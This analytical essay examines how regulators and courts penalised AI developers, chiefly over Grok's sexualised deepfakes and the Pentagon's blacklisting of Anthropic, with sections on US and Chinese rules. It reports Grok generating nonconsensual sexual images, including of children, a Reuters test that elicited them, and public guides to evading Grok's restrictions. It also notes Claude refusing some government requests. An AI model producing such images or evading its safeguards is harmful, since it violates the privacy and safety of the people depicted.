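Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed on 11 January, and the Philippines did the same on the 16th. Each country restored access within about three weeks:

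- **The Philippines** lifted its block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools that endangered children.
- **Malaysia** restored Grok on 23 January after X announced further safeguards.
- **Indonesia** restored it on 1 February after X set out its improvements in a letter, and warned that it could block Grok again.

A national block is a severe first step, but the offence was grave, and the three governments gave xAI a clear way to get the block lifted. They acted much faster than any of the larger regulators. They also had to rely heavily on xAI's promises, because the five days in the Philippine case were hardly enough to test whether new safeguards worked.

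Japan asked X's local subsidiary for improvements on 9 January and suggested it might issue official guidance. A week later X had not replied. Japan's AI law contains no fines, so ignoring the request carried little risk.

### Britain and the European Union

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. Gaps in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots, described in Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, soon limited the investigation. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It could therefore investigate what happened on X, but not the company that made Grok. In February and March Ofcom's researchers used their own accounts and devices to audit Grok on X.

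Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem it said was not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed it, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had not yet decided whether X broke the law. If it concludes that X probably did, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before it can impose a fine.

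Ofcom's update contains no finding that Grok was still making these images in October, though some coverage gives that impression. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions findings, which it credits to Reuters, that Grok did so even when users said the subjects had not consented. That description matches a January test in which Reuters reporters got sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests, so it is weak evidence about Grok's behaviour in the autumn.

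There is better evidence that the problem continued after xAI's promises. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were publicly available.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching features that could greatly change those risks. Ten months later, the Commission had not announced a decision.

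Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland also opened investigations in February. Irish police had 244 investigations under way by early March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

### France and California

French ministers reported Grok's sexual images to prosecutors on 2 January. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data. They had since expanded the case to cover Holocaust denial by Grok, and now added the images. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Musk called the search a political attack.

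The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation. No trial or penalty seems to have followed so far.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry into xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He does not appear to have announced a result, but he sued OpenAI about two months after announcing a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The cases differ in law and evidence, but it would be hard to predict California's penalties from these two.

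### Canada's finding

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was one of the few officials to reach a conclusion. In June he found that xAI and X had used people's personal information without valid consent to make sexualised deepfakes, and that no reasonable person would consider this appropriate.

The companies argued that users were responsible because they chose what to ask for, and that users had "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as part of a business. That seems right because, although someone who asks Grok to undress a colleague is certainly to blame, xAI decides whether Grok will do it.

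Dufresne recommended suspending the tool until the companies had adequate protections, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The companies disagreed with his conclusions but promised further measures. He accepted that they had added several layers of safeguards. However, he declined to call the complaint resolved because he said they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

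The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI’s Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026) notes that Canada's privacy commissioner cannot impose fines or force companies to change their policies. Canada therefore imposed no penalty, but another regulator could use its public finding as a record of an earlier offence.

### Victims and states go to court

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexualised images of her. Three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore sued in March. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato, who had campaigned against AI pornography, is asking a court to make xAI delete images of her and stop Grok from producing more (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026). In September, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that xAI's chatbot had used photographs of her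 to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Both had signed a joint letter to xAI in January, along with 33 other states and territories. The letter's demands included removing existing images and letting X users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures (Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). The two states moved from a warning to a lawsuit, as a graduated system would require, though it took them ten months.

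Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law but has not yet proved how many there were. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, which is trivial for SpaceX, but 100,000 would cost $250 million. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that SpaceX has set aside $530 million for legal claims, only some of them about Grok. Its lawyers evidently think such claims could become expensive.

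### The record so far

| Incident | Who acted | Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about sources, February 2025 | Users and press | Criticism | xAI deleted the instruction |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Users and press | Criticism | xAI publishes Grok's prompts |
| Antisemitic and insulting posts, July 2025 | Turkish court | Block on about 50 posts | Grok itself stayed available |
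| | European Commission | Questions to X in September | No public finding |
| Sexual images, from December 2025 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | National blocks | All lifted by 1 February |
| | Apple | Private threat to remove Grok | Grok stayed after changes |
| | Ofcom | Investigation of X | Open, no finding |
| | European Commission | Investigation of X | Open, no decision |
| | Paris prosecutors | Search and summons | Open |
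| | California | Inquiry and letter | No announced result |
| | Canada | Finding of a violation | Not resolved, no power to fine |
| | Virginia and Oregon | Letter, then lawsuits | Pending |

The consequences clearly grew. The first two incidents brought no formal action, the third brought a narrow court order and some questions, and the fourth brought national blocks, a police search and lawsuits. But the fourth was also by far the most serious and had the most victims. A company with a clean record would probably have faced much the same response if it had flooded a social network with sexual images of women and children. The record is therefore good evidence that penalties rise with the seriousness of an incident, but it gives little reason to think they also rise with repetition.

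### Did anyone treat xAI as a repeat offender?

Among the regulators, the European Commission came closest to escalating its response. By January it had already questioned X about Grok's antisemitic posts, and it may have moved faster as a result. But it had made no finding about those posts, and a regulator can't fairly count an unproved accusation as an offence. When it announced the new investigation, it concentrated on the sexual images and did not describe them as a repeat failure.

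The Paris prosecutors went further in one respect by combining several complaints about X and Grok into a single case. If a court found the companies guilty on more than one complaint, it could consider the whole pattern when setting a sentence. That would still fall short of punishing a later offence more heavily because of an earlier conviction.

In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom confirms that it had issued no notices to X or xAI over AI-generated intimate images before the present case, so it had no earlier action on such images to escalate. In May 2026 it accepted commitments from X on hate and terrorist content, but it told MLex that these were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

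The four Grok incidents form a fairly consistent pattern if they are viewed as xAI's failures to test and supervise its own product. xAI blamed the first three on changes it had failed to check properly, and it then released an image tool whose misuse the press had reported months before. Defenders of the regulators could reply that the incidents were too different to count as repetitions. A biased instruction about Musk's critics has little in common with a sexual picture of a child, and the instruction probably broke no law. This objection has some merit, since a villager who took firewood too early would not expect a heavier fine for later damaging a dike.

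Corporate structure makes such a pattern harder to penalise. The Commission and Ofcom are investigating X, which runs the social network, over a chatbot that xAI built. Both companies now belong to SpaceX. A regulator that records offences under one company's name could easily miss an offence listed under another.

### The fine that was not about Grok

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaches involving blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to public data. People sometimes cite this fine as a penalty for Grok, but it came about three weeks before the flood of images began.

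The breach over researchers' access matters for Grok because groups that study X need that access to count harmful posts. A fine for obstructing this monitoring may make the next incident easier to measure, although it does not penalize this one.

In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the December decision. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and that the Commission said it would defend the case. The Act requires the Commission to consider repeated violations when it sets a fine, so the December decision could increase a later penalty over Grok. If X wins, the Commission would lose the clearest earlier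 offence it could count against the company.

### What Musk and his companies say

Musk at first treated the images as a joke, posting that he could not stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. When British prime minister Keir Starmer refused to rule out banning X, Musk said the government wanted "any excuse for censorship". On 14 January he said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had made. His denial was narrow, since many complaints concerned children in underwear or transparent clothes.

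The charge of censorship has some force against a ban on X, which would have cut millions of people off from lawful news and argument. Turkey's order against posts that insulted its president also shows that governments use such powers to protect themselves. The charge is much weaker against a rule that Grok must not digitally undress strangers, because that rule leaves users free to express any opinion.

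By November SpaceX Super Intelligence had changed its tone. It told reporters that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that it adjusted its protections as abusers changed tactics, AsiaOne reports. It has also brought at least three lawsuits against people it accuses of misusing Grok. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes one against a man who allegedly made images of adults and children. Suing the worst users may deter others, but it also supports the company's argument that users are at fault.

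### New rules or better enforcement?

The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) the day after the EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. She asked whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. X had already published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. None of them mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

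Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have included it in its risk report. The duty to write these reports means little if companies can leave a chatbot out of them. She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the round-the-clock monitoring xAI had promised in May, unless a separate team did the monitoring.

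Vergnolle worries more about later cases. Almost everyone agrees that sexual images of children are illegal, so this should be among the easiest cases a regulator will face. If the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences here, she sees little reason to expect them for disinformation or addictive design.

Her argument is persuasive about Grok on X, where the duties already existed when the images appeared and the Commission had the power to enforce them. It is less persuasive about Grok's own app and website. Ofcom's trouble with xAI shows that a law written for social networks can fail to cover the company that makes the chatbot, whereas the new EU ban applies to the AI system itself. But a ban also needs someone to investigate, reach a finding and impose a penalty, and the Commission has so far completed only part of its investigation into the Grok images.

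## What happens when governments penalise values that others defend?

Almost nobody defends an AI system that makes sexual images of children, so the regulators investigating Grok can be confident that the rule is right. But governments have also penalised or threatened AI developers over values that many people share. Ostrom's irrigators had a say in their rules, and fining one of them reassured the rest that the rule still held. If the people bound by a rule think it is wrong, a fine mostly shows them who has the power to impose it.

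In one open dispute over a rule, the Japanese village of Hirano was lenient and accepted the fine as a donation to the school. The US government's disagreement with Anthropic in 2026 was just as open, but the government responded with laws written to stop saboteurs.

### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human deciding to do so. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only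 in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. While the limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

The department's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how a country defends itself. They answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while Anthropic's managers answer to none of these for their views on warfare. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military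 uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer should be able to refuse to sell its product for a job the product can't do safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that legislators had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible, so a use could be lawful only because the law was out of date. The department didn't have to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

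The department reportedly accepted similar limits from OpenAI hours after it broke with Anthropic. Its dispute with Anthropic may therefore have been less about the limits than about who had the final say over them.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist in a week

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced further measures and signed the formal designation on 3 March.

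| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The department stops buying Claude | The department | No court has ruled against it |
| Supply chain risk designation | Contractors using Claude in their work for the department | Upheld under one law, rejected under another |
| President's order to stop using Anthropic's products | All federal agencies, including those with no security role | A California court ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
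| Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | All military contractors, even in unrelated work | Rejected in California; the government conceded it had no legal basis |

According to the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the government had never before applied the designation to an American company. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers. It was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties and covered only intelligence contracts.

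More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in force. In October it was still warning investors that government actions could damage its revenue and reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

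### Why two courts disagreed

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

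Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The law at issue before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law at issue before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, which fits an American supplier more easily.

The judges also differed on the risks Anthropic posed. Lin found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version first. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training, and that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. The D.C. Circuit was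 also concerned about a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation already under way.

On free speech, the appeals court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for criticising the government in public. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning: Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the department kept doing business with it, and the department acted only when negotiations failed.

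In reply to a similar argument from the government, Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a security risk. In its four-page justification, the department said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

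The appeals court's timeline explains well why the department wanted another supplier, but not why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it to answer customers' questions. Lin's account explains those measures better, though the appeals court was reviewing only the narrower designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have announced a decision by early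 December. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

### A penalty or a customer's choice?

A customer who stops buying a product isn't punishing anyone, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. The department could also reasonably tell contractors which software to use when working for it. But a customer who tells thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the seller is penalising it. The president also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition, a threat no ordinary customer could make.

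The penalty was barely graduated. Anthropic's existing contract allowed the two limits, so the company had broken no rule it had agreed to. The ultimatum was a warning, but it gave Anthropic only three days, and the next step was close to the most severe sanction available. The department could have let the contract lapse or wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures, but according to Notice & Comment, it chose a rarely used law instead.

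Both laws allow a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In the California case, Lin found that Hegseth had stated that no such measures were reasonably available, without any sign that officials had considered the alternatives. He also had to explain the alternatives to Congress, but he did not do so in his letters to its committees.

Defenders of the department can reply that a regulator may start with a severe sanction when the danger is grave, as it could be if an essential tool failed in the middle of an operation. The department's later conduct weakens this reply. On 4 March, the day after the designation, its negotiator emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The email suggests Anthropic might have had a way back, but only by accepting the kind of term it had refused.

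### The order against "woke AI"

The department's dispute was over how it could use Claude. An earlier order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, concerns what AI models tell people. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

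These rules are a customer's terms, one of the four kinds of rule that a developer can break, but the customer is a government. Contracts must give the developer a reasonable period to fix a violation. If the developer doesn't fix it in time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer the cost of removing the model. As written, this process is much more graduated than what happened to Anthropic.

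In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain basic documents about a model, such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of its capabilities and limitations. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. Contracts must treat compliance as important enough to affect payment, so a developer that knowingly gave false assurances could face a fraud claim as well as lose the contract. No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract under these terms.

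Supporters of the order can point to real failures, including the historically false pictures that Gemini produced in 2024. A civil servant who asks for a picture of America's founders should get an accurate one, and taxpayers can fairly expect software that isn't politically biased against half of them. Critics object that the order is itself partisan. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a harmful ideology, and associates that ideology with concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Social scientists study both, and a model that discusses their findings accurately might look biased to an official who reads the order strictly.

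The order applies only to models the government buys. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer may change the version everyone uses.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

A state government went beyond purchasing that same month. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about an experiment in which someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Trump last. Bailey called this deceptive, citing Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He demanded internal records about how the companies chose or suppressed information, and suggested they might lose the legal protection internet companies have from some lawsuits.

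The evidence was very weak. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly refused to produce a ranking. Also, a ranking of presidents is an opinion, whereas consumer protection law deals mainly with false or misleading claims that companies make to customers. Bailey would have had a stronger case if he had shown that a company promised neutrality and secretly trained its chatbot to disparage one party.

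The inquiry does not seem to have led to a penalty, and Bailey left office in September 2025. But answering a demand for internal records costs money, and a company can avoid another demand by making its chatbot refuse questions about the president. That incentive is worrying if the investigating official belongs to the president's party, even if no company is ever fined.

### How China enforces its values

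China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". These services may not generate material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. The rules also prohibit content that most governments restrict, such as incitement to terrorism.

A developer whose service could influence public opinion has to assess its safety and file details with the authorities before releasing it. A technical standard published in 2024 explains how to test the model:

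- The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list of things it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions on a second list, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A developer can't pass by making the model silent about politics.

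Chinese officials also run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were questioning models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. By the end of that year, 302 services had completed the national filing process.

If a released service produces prohibited content, its provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Where other laws don't already set a penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

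In 2024, officials in a district of Chongqing warned the company behind an AI writing website that had generated prohibited content, ordered it to improve its controls and suspended the writing function for 15 days. A national campaign in 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in its first phase. Its targets included tools for undressing people in photographs, which American app stores were struggling to keep out.

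Criminal penalties can be much harsher. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced one developer of the companion app Alien Chat to four years in prison and another to 18 months for profiting from obscene material. The instructions they wrote for the chatbot had led it to have sexual conversations with users. Both developers appealed.

### Does China pass the five tests?

China comes closer to passing the five tests than the United States or the European Union. Officials inspect models before release and can order changes afterwards, so they are likely to detect violations. The first penalties are mild, heavier ones follow if a company refuses to comply, and a company can resume a suspended service after correcting its faults. The Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, also keeps a central list of approved services, so it has a better starting point for a shared record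 than most Western regulators.

China's standard contains exact percentages, but the term "core socialist values" is vague, and officials don't always explain their decisions. An employee at one AI company told the Financial Times that its model failed its first government review for unclear reasons, and that the company spent months guessing and adjusting before it passed.

The larger failure is in accountability. Monitors are supposed to answer to "the governed". If that means developers, they did have some influence. An early draft of the rules required AI output to be true and accurate, but after public comment the government asked companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. If it means the people who live with AI, a Chinese citizen who wants a chatbot to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 can't vote the regulators out, and could be punished for campaigning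 against them. The Cyberspace Administration answers to the leaders of the Communist Party, whose reputation the rules protect.

### When better enforcement does more harm

A ladder of penalties helps whoever controls it. In the earlier worked example, the ladder deterred a company that would have profited from breaking the rule under a flat penalty. That is desirable if the rule bans undressing strangers in images. But if the "breach" is a truthful answer about 1989 that earns the company its users' trust, the company would tell the truth under the flat penalty and stop under the ladder. All the features that make the ladder efficient, including its leniency towards companies accused by mistake, would help to suppress such answers.

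Patchy enforcement at least leaves a penalised developer with alternatives. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business but kept its other customers, some of whom came to it during the boycott of ChatGPT. It also had a second court to turn to. If one authority had controlled purchasing, app stores and the courts, and had shared a record of Anthropic's "offences" with all of them, the company would probably have had to give in.

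Uncertain enforcement can silence companies too. A developer that doesn't know what will anger the next attorney general may avoid politics entirely. This weakens the case for patchy enforcement. That case is weakest for rules that almost everyone accepts, because every gap leaves victims unprotected. It seems reasonable to build strong, coordinated penalties for digitally undressing people without their consent and to be much more cautious about penalties for political slant.

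### Developers impose values too

Defenders of government action can reply that weak enforcement leaves the values of AI systems to the companies that make them, whose managers nobody elected. They can argue that even an imperfect democratic government has a better claim to set the rules than any chief executive. At xAI, one employee reportedly rewrote Grok's instructions to shield Musk and Trump from criticism. Anthropic's limits on surveillance may be wise, but another company could use the same freedom to help a government spy on its opponents.

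This argument is serious, and it is strongest when a few companies supply most people's chatbots and users can't see how the models were trained. But a developer, unlike a government, can't imprison its critics or ban competing chatbots. An elected government can do lasting damage if it uses its power to protect itself from criticism, because voters need free discussion to judge whether to replace it. Rules that make developers disclose their instructions and tests are safer than rules about which answers are acceptable. The guidance on "woke AI" partly takes this approach by asking developers for documents, and people who disagree about neutrality could all use the information in them.

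### What courts and free-speech law can prevent

American law gives developers some protection. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may not punish a group's speech by pressuring other businesses into cutting it off. Lin relied on that case when she ruled for Anthropic. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, that same year, the Court said that a state can't interfere with private speech just to create what it regards as a better balance of opinion. That would be a serious obstacle to a law prescribing how chatbots rank presidents if courts treat a chatbot's answers as its developer's speech, but they haven't settled whether to do so.

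An investigation can itself be unlawful. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking Texas's attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because he was probably retaliating for its reporting. An AI company could make a similar argument against an inquiry like Missouri's.

The US government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. It can specify what its own chatbots should do, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that it could not require health charities to adopt its views on prostitution as a condition of funding. A rule about the model an agency buys is therefore easier to defend than one about what the developer tells everybody else.

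Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, and the Anthropic case shows that the outcome of a legal challenge can depend heavily on which law an official chooses. Anthropic won its first court order 17 days after suing, with the help of expensive lawyers. A small developer might have lost its customers by then, and a Chinese developer could not expect a court to overrule the Communist Party.
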